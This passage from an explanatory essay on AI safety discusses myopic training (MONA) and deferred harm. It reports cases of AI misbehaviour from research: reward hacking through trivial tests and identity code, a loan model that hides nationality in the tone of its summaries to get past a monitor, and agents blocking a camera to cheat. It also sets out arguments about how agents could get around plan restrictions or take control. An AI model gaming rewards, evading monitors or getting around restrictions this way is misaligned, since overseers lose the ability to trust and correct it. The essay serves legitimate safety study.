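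The models gave nearly 32,000 explanations for their moves, and in many of them they discussed how long the game might last. In one, Google's Gemini cited the 25% chance of the game ending and concluded that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". It also had another reason, because its opponent had defected twice in three moves. Gemini adapted its play to the conditions more than OpenAI's models, which stayed cooperative even when that worked against them.

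*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* found steady cooperation in games of undisclosed length, but its revised version no longer counts this as a departure from selfish play. A player who expects the game to continue has a good selfish reason to cooperate as long as the other player does. The result therefore doesn't show what the same models would do if they learned when the game would end.

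### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

davidad's condition, that training shouldn't pass later reward back to earlier actions, is the basis of a method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the reward that follows it in the episode, so training can reinforce a harmless-looking step because it makes a later cheat possible. MONA gives each action credit only for its own step. The agent learns to maximise

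r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

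In one of the three settings used to test MONA, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, regardless of how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, an ordinarily trained model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward but did worse on thorough tests that the models never saw.

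In another setting, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In Farquhar and colleagues' data, income and expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, MONA reached about that score and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything.

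The last setting comes closest to a constraint that stops applying. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, agents trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

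None of these settings has a constraint that expires, so they test deferral only indirectly. MONA should help most when the planner has to prepare something now to gain from it later, and less when the gain is immediate and only the harm comes later. The builder who lays the light membrane saves £3,000 on the day of purchase, and a method that rewards each step separately would still reward that step. Only the overseer's disapproval could prevent that choice, and only if the overseer expected the leak in month 30. Approval agents have the same weakness.

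Letting the overseer see what actually happens can undo the method. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the loans. They therefore recommend that approval depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether an action would help the overseer finish the task. At the other extreme, the overseer carries out every plan in the real world and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

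Overseers can also be wrong about the future they imagine. In an interview by Filan (2025), DeepMind researcher David Lindner argued that the first steps of a cheat usually look odd, so an overseer who hasn't spotted the cheat has no reason to prefer them to ordinary steps. Filan raised an objection by Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, expects a bestseller without realizing the book will be propaganda, and approves. The agent then earns reward for a harmful long plan even though its training covered only the first paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its actions.

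Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that just lists the expected answers. Lindner argues for the method on the grounds that a model has less room for tricks in one step than in ten, so cheating is easier to spot. That holds for most tasks, but a model can schedule a harmful program in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps too small to do unacceptable damage, but they don't know how small that would be for a very capable system.

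Heath tested a more realistic overseer by replacing the ideal approval signal with one learned from examples. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything gets no chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. He suggests trying the method next in simulated trading, where the equivalent of blocking the camera is taking a position that lowers measured risk while raising real exposure. Oz's fund, with its hidden bets, would be a good test case.

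### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to relying on plan classes that make deferral hard is that they are often less useful. For example, a planner whose effects all fade by the deadline can't build a bridge that lasts. People also want software that runs overnight and agents that can sign contracts and find solutions nobody had thought of. The abilities needed for these tasks are largely the same as those that make deferral easy.

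The MONA experiments show a drawback of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. They give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose cheating people could still detect and correct. But MONA can do better than imitating an expert. They prove that, if training works perfectly, using the expert's estimates of future reward as the approval gives an agent that scores at least as well as the expert.

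Collman broadened the objection about penalties on complicated outputs. He expected the penalties to remove helpful behaviour along with harmful behaviour, and didn't think a system could help in ways people hadn't considered while being unable to produce harmful output.

davidad is blunt about the limits of his own shutdown timer. Any set of actions and length of time sufficient to save the world, he writes, would also be sufficient to take control of it. A planner with a slightly wrong goal would probably take control, because it could then secure that goal for the rest of its time. He adds that the damage would be hard to repair after the deadline, so a short objective horizon gives little protection once the planner can do that much.

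But much valuable work needs far less. For example, davidad thinks people could probably specify the work of his solar-panel robots, though he concedes that such work wouldn't by itself end the period of greatest danger from AI. He argues that very rapid economic growth doesn't require giving everyone direct access to general-purpose systems, if people can agree on specifications for narrow uses. Agreeing on specifications seems plausible for installing panels or running a warehouse, but less so for research, where nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like.

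Moving a job into a safer class can also be harder than it looks. A company worried about an agent that deploys software might have the agent only write the program and let staff install it. The agent could no longer start anything itself, but its job would now resemble producing engineering designs for others to build, where harm is just as easy to defer. The change helps only to the extent that the staff understand what they are installing.

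An agent can get around a restriction on plans by choosing a similar plan that the restriction doesn't cover. If designers forbid it to schedule programs, it can write a file that another program reads every morning. If they forbid it to make contracts, it can hint to a supplier that its owner will buy again next year. A list of permitted actions leaves fewer gaps than a list of banned ones, but permitted actions can still combine to cause harm after the deadline. A robot that installs solar panels and may only drill, fasten and connect could drill in the quickest place, where water gets in after three winters.

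The restriction must also last as long as the planner does. If a robot may leave its cell once the constraint ends at T, the check has to cover everything the robot could do outside.
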